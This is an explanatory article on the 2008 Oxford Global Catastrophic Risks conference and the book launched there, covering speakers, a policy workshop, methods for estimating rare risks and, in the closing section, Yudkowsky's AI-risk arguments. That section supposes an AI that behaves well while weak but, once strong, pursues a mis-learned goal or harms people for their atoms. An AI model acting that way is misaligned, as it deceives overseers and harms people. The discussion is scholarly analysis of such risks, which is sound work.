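# The 2008 Oxford Conference on Global Catastrophic Risks and the Book Launched There

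## The conference, its speakers and the framing of the book

The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference took place at the Saïd Business School in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. It covered dangers that could kill millions of people or end the human species, from asteroid impacts and pandemics to nuclear war and machines more intelligent than humans. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) organised the meeting and launched a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on the first evening. The institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had edited it with the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. A one-day policy workshop followed on 21 July.

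FHI was small at the time of the conference. Bostrom had founded it in 2005 with money from the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. He hired three researchers, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, their early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to improve capacities such as cognition and lifespan. By 2008 global catastrophic risk was one of four research programmes, alongside enhancement, rationality and future technologies. The idea for the book dates from 2004, before FHI existed, when Ćirković, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was staying in Oxford.

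### Why treat these dangers as one subject

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) raise an obvious objection to their own book, that its topics have little to do with one another. They ask whether it makes any more sense than a book on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium".

Part of their answer is that some of these risks have similar physical effects. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and change the climate, so research on how crops grow under a darkened sky applies to all three. Many disasters, whatever their cause, also do much of their damage through the breakdown of social order that follows. Errors of judgement recur across risks too. A bias that leads people to underrate pandemics may well lead them to underrate nuclear terrorism, and a correction developed for one case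 can help in others.

The last reason is that attention is scarce and protection is expensive, so somebody has to decide which risks to reduce first. Bostrom and Ćirković worry that people who look at risks one at a time will fixate on whichever one or two have caught the public's or experts' imagination, or will take a precaution against one danger that makes another worse.

The argument from scarce money is stronger than the argument from cooling. Cooling links three of the dangers in the book but has no bearing on a lasting world dictatorship. The argument from scarce money would hold even if the risks had no common cause, because a government that pays to reduce one risk rather than another has already compared them, well or badly.

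### What counts as a global catastrophe

The editors deliberately define "global catastrophic risk" loosely, as any risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region escapes unharmed, while one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, does not. The editors set no exact threshold between these two levels.

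Many past events meet the upper bound for a global catastrophe. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

Bostrom and Ćirković grade the severity of risks by probability, scope and intensity. Scope is the range of people affected, which can be personal, local, global or trans-generational. A trans-generational risk affects everyone alive and all the generations that could come after. Intensity is how badly the event affects people, which can be imperceptible, endurable or terminal. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, while the Spanish flu was global and endurable. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity.

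In this scheme, existential risks are trans-generational in scope and terminal in intensity. An existential risk threatens to extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Bostrom and Ćirković set these risks apart because recovery would be impossible, which rules out learning by trial and error. They write that how much worse such an event would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on the controversial question of how much weight to give the lives of people who might never exist.

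The editors also widened the field considerably by including "subjective" risks, which may exist only because of what we do not know. Their example is a cave that might contain a lion. The cave may be empty, but a person who cannot tell has reason to stay out. That is why the book has a chapter on particle accelerators, although most experts believed, and the editors thought it very likely, that accelerator experiments could not cause a global disaster.

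### The layout of the volume

Oxford University Press published the book on 3 July 2008. After the introduction come 21 chapters in four parts.

The background part, on how to think about these risks, opens with the astrophysicist Fred Adams on the eventual fate of the Earth and the universe. It then covers evolution, apocalyptic belief, cognitive bias, observation selection effects (distortions of evidence that arise because only survivors can observe it), the analysis of complex systems, and insurance. The last chapter in this part is by the American judge Richard Posner, on public policy. Three chapters deal with risks from nature: supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. The part on unintended consequences covers climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse. The part on hostile acts covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism,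 biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

Bostrom and Ćirković say this division is a convenience and often arbitrary. An earthquake is natural, but its death toll depends on where and how people have built. The conference programme supports their point, since its organisers sorted several of the same topics differently. They put pandemics and biotechnology under nature, and they put nanotechnology under unintended consequences, whereas the book puts it under hostile acts. The editors also warn readers not to take page counts as a ranking of the risks. They admit that their selection leans towards smaller risks that scientists have studied more.

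The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote the foreword. He begins with a 1903 lecture in which H. G. Wells said it was impossible to show why something should not end the human story. He then separates two kinds of new danger. Some come from what humanity does collectively, such as climate change and the loss of species. Others come from the growing power of individuals and small groups, above all through synthetic biology, which might let a single fanatic make a lethal weapon. Rees observes that when early steam boilers exploded, the results were horrible but limited, and that in a connected world this limit has gone. He recommends assessing risks as insurers do, by multiplying probability by consequences. He discusses AI in a few lines and asks readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas from the fringe of science fiction.

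### Four days at the Saïd Business School

Bostrom opened the meeting on the Thursday evening with the good news that "no existential catastrophe has happened". Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American magazine *Reason*, reported the remark in *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, the second of his three dispatches. Bostrom also said that people were safer than ever from small and medium threats, and that the biggest risks were human-made and probably decades away, which left time to prepare. He asked his listeners not to overlook present disasters, such as the 15 million deaths a year from infectious disease, because of these risks. Bailey described the audience as small and "rather dapper". He disclosed that FHI had paid for his travel and said it had put no conditions on his reporting.

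The keynote speaker was Sir Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who had advised British prime ministers on climate change. His worries were of an older kind than Bostrom's: overpopulation, degraded land, shortages of fresh water, climate change, fossil fuels and the destruction of species. He later added new technology as a seventh. In the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Tickell wrote that technology could save or destroy humanity, depending on how people govern it. He finished by looking back from an imagined 2100 in which the population had fallen to 2.5 billion and people lived in dispersed communities with local farming.

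Bailey was not persuaded. He noted that the world's population was 2.5 billion in 1950, when Tickell was twenty, and suspected nostalgia. He countered the prediction of water wars by citing Aaron Wolf of Oregon State University, whose research found that countries sharing a river usually cooperate. He also quoted Martin Jenkins of the United Nations Environment Program, who held that even the worst projected losses of biodiversity would not in themselves threaten human survival. Bailey had little sympathy for Tickell's politics, but the point about biodiversity is fair in the editors' own terms, since most of what Tickell feared could be a global catastrophe but very little of it would count as an existential one without further argument.

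Friday's theme was "contexts". Jonathan Wiener, then president of the Society for Risk Analysis, gave the first lecture, on what he called the tragedy of the uncommons. The name refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource has a reason to take too much and together they ruin it. Wiener argued that societies can get better at handling that problem. When a fishery's catches shrink year by year, for example, people notice and complain, and a government that set its first quota too high can lower the next one. But a rare and extreme disaster gives few visible warnings of the sort that stir voters, and the first lesson may come too late to use. So as societies solve their commons problems, the uncommon ones make up more of the remaining danger. Wiener later developed the lecture into an article, *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), on the psychological habits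 and political forces behind the neglect of such disasters.

The argument explains why governments might overlook rare disasters, but it does not show which ones deserve attention, and governments may be right to ignore some of them. Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher, wrote up the meeting on his blog in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (Sandberg, 2008). He allows that worrying about huge disasters may be a luxury of people who have dealt with the small ones, but he also compares the situation to a forest where firefighters put out every small fire, so that dead wood builds up and fuels a huge one.

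In Friday's remaining talks, Eliezer Yudkowsky and James Hughes spoke on biased thinking about doomsday, Peter Taylor on insurance, Christopher Wills on ecological diversity, and Robin Hanson on social collapse. The new collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had revived the fear that an experiment might destroy the world, and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano used it as a case study in how far established physics lets scientists anticipate the consequences of the unknown.

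Saturday began with talks about space. David Morrison reported that the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that come near the Earth, had already catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous ones, but that no organisation was responsible for deflecting one. Arnon Dar spoke on exploding stars, William Napier on comets and Adams on the end of the universe. The virologist John Oxford thought the 1918 influenza was a better guide to the next pandemic than SARS, because quarantine had been enough to control SARS. He argued that small outbreaks in 1916 had given warning of the 1918 virus and that the warning was ignored. Ali Nouri then spoke on biotechnology. Talks on hostile acts followed, with Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war and William Potter and Gary Ackerman on nuclear terrorism.

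The first speaker on Sunday was Steve Rayner, director of Oxford's James Martin Institute, which co-sponsored the event. He asked why some people find predictions of catastrophe believable. He argued that prophecies of doom follow a regular pattern, in which a force greater than humanity (gods, ancestors, nature) is about to intervene and people are morally obliged either to reform in time or to build a better order once the present one is destroyed. He found this pattern in medieval millenarian movements, Melanesian cargo cults and ultra-left political groups, and held that modern warnings fit it even when they are presented as scientific.

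Rayner attributed belief in catastrophe to how a group organises itself. In Sandberg's summary of the theory, egalitarian groups lean towards catastrophism, while competitive individuals who trust in markets lean away from it. Each camp also prefers problems that suit its methods. Egalitarians favour issues where the stakes or the uncertainty are high, since these seem to call for decisions about values. Technocrats try to reduce both to a level where their techniques work, and market enthusiasts prefer problems in between, where individuals can try out their own solutions.

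Rayner's point was awkward for an audience that had come to discuss global catastrophes. It also has an obvious limit, since knowing why a group is inclined to believe a warning does not show whether the warning is true. His scheme fits Tickell better than Hanson, an economist who took human extinction seriously and proposed a market as part of the response. Still, Bostrom made a similar point the next day, when he told the policy workshop that arguments about catastrophic risk were often proxies for wider social disputes.

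After Rayner, the conference turned to unintended consequences. Yudkowsky covered AI, and Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix covered molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom with very small machines). A paper by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Toby Ord dealt with estimating tiny probabilities, and Dave Frame covered climate change. Ćirković closed the meeting that afternoon.

Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, wrote that the conference was meant to bring together some of the book's authors, and it brought together most of them. Chapter authors gave 14 of the 21 lectures on the programme. Posner, Frank Wilczek (the physicist who wrote on accelerators) and Bryan Caplan (an economist who wrote on totalitarianism) were not on the programme, and neither were those who wrote the chapters on supervolcanoes, pandemics and systems analysis. Tickell,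 Wiener, Rayner, Mangano, Morrison and Oxford spoke without having written for the volume. They partly filled the gaps, with Mangano speaking on physics and Oxford on influenza. No lecture was devoted to supervolcanoes or totalitarianism.

### What the participants feared, and what the press reported

AI had one of the 21 lectures, fifty minutes on the last morning, while space had four. Despite this schedule, Sandberg listed the leading existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) and "other bangs", his term for extinction events that nobody has thought of yet. He judged the probability of these risks low in 2008 but likely to grow. Threats from space seemed to be receding, and nobody took physics disasters seriously. Concern about nuclear war was rising again because recent simulations suggested that the smoke from burning cities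 would ruin harvests and that famine would kill more people than the bombs. Sandberg considered climate change "milder" than most of the dangers under discussion, whereas Rees calls it the century's number-one environmental challenge in his foreword.

Bailey gave a similar account in Reason's *The End of Humanity*. He reported that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not consider either an existential risk, and that AI and nanotechnology were the two risks that could cause human extinction. The two observers agree on the main point despite having quite different sympathies, though both were giving impressions. Sandberg and Bostrom collected the participants' own estimates in an informal poll, published as *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

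There was no such agreement on likelihoods. Sandberg wrote that practically every dispute at the meeting was about probability in some form, and some of the disagreement arose because people had different periods in mind. A giant meteor is very unlikely to strike in any one year but nearly certain to strike eventually, so two people can rank the risk quite differently and both be right.

Other objections were moral. Hanson suggested trading tickets to refuges, so that prices would show which dangers were growing. According to *Rationally considering the end of the world* (Wood, 2008), one listener asked how anyone could gamble on mass death, and another asked whether it was unjust to shut people out. David Wood, an executive at the smartphone software company Symbian who took a holiday to attend, doubted that the scheme would work but liked its purpose. He was more struck by the general talks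 on bias than by those on any single danger.

CNN previewed the event as a "first of its kind" conference, in a report that the blog post *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) reproduces. The claim seems to have been Bostrom's as well, though Bailey put it more cautiously, writing that Bostrom thought it might be the first conference ever to consider the whole range of such risks. The CNN report mentioned asteroids and nuclear terrorism near the top but gave most of its space to the merger of humans with machines, quoting at length the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was not on the programme.

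### The policy workshop

On the Monday, many of the speakers stayed on for a workshop chaired by Tickell and meant to bring academics and policymakers together. His research assistant, Samuel Evans, prepared the account in Tickell and colleagues (2008), *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*. It lists 28 participants, two of them from the British government. Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on adaptation to climate change at the environment department, Defra, and John Tesh was deputy director of capabilities at the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that prepares for emergencies.

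The workshop produced six recommendations. The government should:

- pay more attention to the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years, and fund research on their effects, so as to find the measures that need an early start;
- do more in international efforts against the spread of nuclear material, specifically highly enriched uranium;
- plan for several catastrophes at once, for the interactions between them, and for a breakdown of civil order or international relations;
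- use its Climate Change Bill and Water and Food Bill to create a steadier market for investment in adaptation;
- assess catastrophic risks with the best forecasting methods available, such as prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts), while watching for bias and institutional agendas;
- promote an international process for assessing the risks of new biotechnologies that could help people make biological weapons, and for finding ways to regulate them.

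Some of these trace back to particular exchanges at the meeting. Potter said that about 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium was scattered around the world, that civilian users could nearly always replace it with a less dangerous grade, and that Britain had been "unacceptably silent" on the matter. The advice on simultaneous disasters responds to an admission, during discussion of Hamza-Goodacre's talk, that little work was under way on combinations such as a financial crisis and major flooding.

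None of the six recommendations covers AI or nanotechnology, although Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix all attended and both subjects were on Sandberg's list of top concerns. The reason is not recorded. It may be that officials were already responsible for uranium and flood defences, while in 2008 it would have been hard to identify a civil servant to receive a recommendation about superintelligence.

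Tesh described a National Risk Register, due for publication that August, which would set out the likelihood and impact of emergencies over the next five years. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks would not materialise in five, ten or even fifteen years, and that societies which put off preparing would be much less resilient when they did. Tesh replied that his office was free to look further ahead, but that a five-year assessment allowed it to anticipate most of the common risks in good time. This is a reasonable defence of the register, but it does not answer the objection, which was about uncommon risks.

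## How to judge the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened

Insurers price fire coverage using records of past house fires. No such record can exist for human extinction, and for most of the dangers in the 2008 volume the record is short or nonexistent. Several contributors therefore wrote about estimation itself, including the mistakes people make when they guess at rare disasters and how much people can learn from a past they survived.

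### Errors of judgement

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws on research by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They studied the mental shortcuts people use to judge probability and the regular errors, or biases, that result.

One mental shortcut, called availability, is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Their subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underrate the risk of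 extinction because it has never happened. That is plausible but not certain, since films supply vivid examples of the end of the world. Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films in stories about AI.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination and social justice, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability. 89% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The fallacy can make people feel too safe as well as too alarmed, since a promise of safety that depends on five things going right can sound more likely to hold than it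 is. People also underrate dangers that can happen in several ways. If seven independent disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 52%.

Scope neglect means failing to respond to the size of a problem. A 1993 survey asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. One group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman argues that people respond to a mental picture of one exhausted bird, which stays the same whatever the number.

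People show overconfidence when they have to give a range. Alpert and Raiffa asked subjects for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces. The true answer should have fallen outside about 20 of 1,000 ranges, but it fell outside 426. In a second experiment, subjects who had seen their scores and heard the problem explained still missed 19% of the time, down from 34%.

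These findings have held up fairly well, with some qualifications. Critics of the Linda experiment suggested that the students had misread the question, so Yudkowsky cites a version with real money in which 65% of 125 students still chose a bet that could not be the better one. But psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer found that the error becomes much rarer when the question asks how many women out of a hundred fit each description. The bird survey is an extreme case. In another survey, the number of areas protected had a small effect, and residents of four western American states would pay 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

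A bigger limitation, which Yudkowsky admits, is that nobody had run such experiments on existential risk. Knowing that people misjudge egg production does not show how far, or in which direction, to correct an estimate of the odds of nuclear war. He also warns that a list of biases is dangerous to anyone who applies it only to opponents. He applies it to himself, recalling that he once gave a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. He calls this "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such precise numbers. The dates look less foolish now that language models have come into wide use, which happened before 2025, but whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as AI.

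His conference lecture, "Rationally Considering the End of the World", was about the attitude people need before they make any estimate. According to the *Lecture Abstracts*, he argued that nobody could have planned a Moon landing while thinking of the Moon as a wondrous tale, and that people must likewise treat catastrophe as an engineering problem. In the chapter, he observes that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to the idea of extinction by saying that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive.

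### Millennial habits of thought

The sociologist James Hughes looked at errors that come from culture. His chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's volume is about millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one after its destruction. Christian premillennialists expect terrible times first and think people cannot change the timetable. Amillennialists believe the perfect age has already begun in some institution, such as the Church. Postmillennialists believe people must do certain things to bring it about. Hughes finds all three outlooks among Marxists too. Some waited for capitalism to collapse by its own laws, others took Stalin's Soviet Union for a paradise, and Leninists thought a revolutionary party had to lead the way.

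Hughes uses this history to identify four distortions to watch for: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. He also finds them in talk about technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "Singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence and other technologies would transform human life beyond recognition. Hughes considers Kurzweil uniformly optimistic and also rather fatalistic, because in Kurzweil's account wars and depressions do not slow the trend. The computer scientist Bill Joy shared many of Kurzweil's assumptions about what was coming but expected disaster, and in 2000 he called for people to give up some lines of research.

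Hughes thinks millennial feeling can sometimes be useful. His example is the "millennium bug", the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Some people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and the day passed quietly. Hughes thinks the anxiety helped to get the work done, though he accepts that people still dispute its cost and whether it was needed. He worries more that all four distortions lead people to undervalue ordinary politics, and that believers may come to see anyone who disagrees as an enemy of humanity.

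Hughes is also careful not to treat the diagnosis as proof that a fear is unfounded. Fear during the Cuban missile crisis was apocalyptic and entirely justified. Yudkowsky makes the same point more sharply. A critic can call a novel about an asteroid strike immature, but we can learn how often asteroids hit only from astronomy and the historical record. Hughes's list can help people decide which of their own beliefs to check again, but it can't give them the probability of a catastrophe.

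### What survivors can learn from the past

Ćirković's chapter is about a possible flaw in the historical record. A disaster that leaves nobody alive can't appear in anyone's history, so the absence of such disasters from the record might lead people to underestimate the risk.

Suppose that during some period a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has probability P, and that observers survive it with probability Q. Take 1,000 planets like the Earth, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and observers remain on 50 of those. They also live on the 500 planets that escaped. Of the 550 planets with anyone to look, 50 have the catastrophe in their past, which is one in eleven, or about 0.09. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

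P(catastrophe, given that observers exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The 2008 chapter at one point describes Q as the chance of extinction, but the formula works only if Q is the chance of survival. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) defines Q that way and uses the same numbers. It concludes that the real probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the paper argues that history should give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

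The argument applies to natural hazards that strike at random and leave traces on Earth, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ćirković also used it against a well-known defence of particle accelerators. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who later wrote the book's foreword, pointed out that cosmic rays with higher energies than any laboratory could reach had struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković objected that every observer anywhere would find the same thing, however common such disasters were. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to avoid this problem in 2005 by using the ages of planets. Earth-like planets elsewhere are on average about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would have appeared earlier than humans did. They concluded that such disasters happen at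 most about once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such correction is necessary. He imagines a long line of generations, with a chance P of an eruption before each one. Someone in generation n looks back and counts k eruptions, all of which life survived. The probability of that particular history is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last part is the chance of having survived k eruptions. It does not contain P, so it cannot help the observer choose between values of P. The observer should estimate P from the count, as one would estimate the bias of a coin. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once you have counted the heads, you learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

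The figure of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that P is 0.5 and so should expect survivors to find eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But survivors who find that record should not conclude that P is 0.5, because a world that dangerous would hardly ever last. After 20 periods, life would remain in about six such worlds in a million, compared with 18 in a hundred if P were one in eleven.

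Thomas has the stronger argument. When Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to a series of disasters, the survival term depends on how deadly the disasters are, not on how frequent they are, as Thomas's argument requires. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, though tentatively. But Thomas expects controversy over one step, which concerns how people should reason about which of many possible observers they are. His conclusion also requires a long record. Surviving one period is weak evidence about the next, and earlier history doesn't help estimate the risk from a weapon invented last year.

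The doomsday argument, which Ćirković's chapter also covers, involves the same puzzle about observers. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie proposed that people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the humans who will ever live. Your place in the order of births is about 60 billion, which is ten million times more likely if there will be 100 billion humans in all than if there will be a billion billion. Even someone who first gave the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance against the larger would therefore end up about 91% sure of it. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption of a random draw is not obviously true. It also depends on who counts as an observer, a question that Ćirković acknowledges has troubled the whole field.

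### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a good estimate comes from people who make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this thought from their conference lecture. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives the probability of X if A is true, but what everyone wants to know is the probability of X:

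P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Even dividing the report's figure by a hundred would barely change the total.

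A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. Physicists make mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

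Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which was about to start. Some people feared that a collision in such a machine might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. Others feared that it might make "strange matter" that converted the Earth into more of itself, or a black hole that swallowed the planet. Frank Wilczek, who had helped to describe the first possibility in 1982, wrote the book's chapter on the subject. According to Baum, in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, Wilczek argued that the experiments pose no credible risk. Mangano was even more confident in his lecture. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes him as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and contains the obvious retort that the chance of a mistake in the estimate must be far larger.

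Ord and colleagues asked what would make the risk acceptable. With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a world population of 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for more work by a group that included people from outside physics.

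The physicists' best answer is that their case rests on several arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings first showed that several different theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If that is wrong, any stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If that is wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter during the planet's lifetime or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument guards against the failure of the one before. If each of the three had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

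The case against the collider is weakest in its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Finding a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. If that chance is one in a billion rather than one in a thousand, the correction to the original report becomes negligible. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody knows what value to use, and take this as a reason for further study. That is fair for a machine that could destroy the Earth, but their formula alone cannot show that the risk was too high.

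Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed safety argument has also become doubtful. They said that an earlier American collider, the RHIC, had run for five years on the basis of a report that did not account for observation selection, until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. If Thomas is right, the report needed no correction on this point. The example would still show that experts can be wrong about such arguments, but the mistake would be Tegmark and Bostrom's.

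The collider has run for years without harm since CERN first sent beams around it in September 2008. That rules out a large yearly risk, but not a risk of one in a million.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Posner's chapter is about how much a government should spend on reducing a risk once it has estimated the probability. According to Baum, Posner uses cost-benefit analysis to argue that society should do much more about global catastrophes even if one puts a very low dollar value on humanity's survival. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of 6.5 billion lives is worth only $50,000, far less than rich countries normally assume, and future generations are worth nothing. Extinction would then cost $325 trillion, and removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of it would be worth $325 million a year.

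This shows how much is at stake, but not that any particular programme is worth paying for. A government also needs to know how far its money would reduce the risk, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself. The price put on a life is also unreliable, because economists often derive it from what people would pay to avoid small dangers, and scope neglect distorts those answers. In one survey that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay $3.78 to remove a drinking-water risk of 0.004 deaths a year per thousand people, and $15.23 to remove a risk of 2.43 deaths. If these are yearly payments per person, the first answer implies a value of about $945,000 per life and the second about $6,300.

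*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reasonably defends using rough, disputed probabilities, because when doing nothing is itself a choice, there is nothing better to work with. It also addresses the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can forbid anything by claiming a large enough disaster. Part of its reply is that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but that doesn't help with colliders, where they are tiny. Ord and colleagues have a better reply for trivial cases. Dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out.

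Peter Taylor, who worked at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, considered what his industry could contribute. Insurers cannot cover the end of the world, because nobody would be left to collect, but their computer models have made many extreme losses easier to estimate. In his lecture, Taylor said he expected those models to fall short for new dangers such as biotechnology. Yacov Haimes, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, argued in his chapter that numerical measures of risk can hide important complexities, and recommended studying the whole system instead. His advice matters for the policy workshop's example of a financial crisis during major flooding, because separate estimates for the two events would miss how each hampers the response to the other.

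## What the book says about particular dangers

### Artificial intelligence

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters, and physicists could use well-tested theory to argue that the collider was safe. There was no comparable evidence or theory for artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for the volume two years before it was published, and found no major works on the subject to cite. He argues about what intelligent machines might be like and gives no numerical estimate of the danger.

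He starts with the habit of imagining other minds as human. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that a giant insect would be attracted to women. People imagine other minds this way even when it contradicts what they say they believe. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil studied people who said that God could attend to many things at once. When the same people retold stories about God, they had him deal with events one at a time. Another group, who heard the stories told about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, also pictured it as human-like, though less strongly.

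Human minds are alike because they share an evolutionary history, which an AI would lack. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humanity fits inside a tiny dot, and suggests that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. So nobody can say what goals AIs in general will have. Yudkowsky uses the term "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the assumption that a superintelligence will do something, such as bake a cheesecake the size of a city, just because it could. He finds this fallacy in predictions of doom as well as in promises of miracle cures. People can, however, choose which mind to build, and he calls a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity "Friendly AI". An AI with other goals could kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms that it could use for something else.

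Designers do not pick minds at random, so the wide range of possible minds does not show that a real AI would be very different from a human mind. Yudkowsky's case therefore also depends on the claims that events may move too fast for anyone to correct a mistake and that good intentions are not enough.

The claim about speed comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design would become better at making further improvements, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of further splits each split causes, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The builders added material slowly and steadily,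 in layers, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

Now let k be the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. The total that follows from a single improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is below 1

If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process stops, but if k is 1.0006, the process never stops. A small advance by researchers could therefore have a sudden and very large effect. But the comparison with a reactor does not show that AI has such a threshold. In a reactor, k hardly changes from one generation of neutrons to the next, whereas an AI might use up the easy improvements first.

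Yudkowsky divides failures into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the program does not do what its makers think it does. His example is a story that he admits may be apocryphal. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest, and it correctly sorted 100 pictures not used in its training. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the same way, an AI that learned to value smiling faces might behave well while it was weak, but cover the galaxy in tiny pictures of smiles once it was strong. Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's proposal for happiness-seeking machines. Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply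 to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general.

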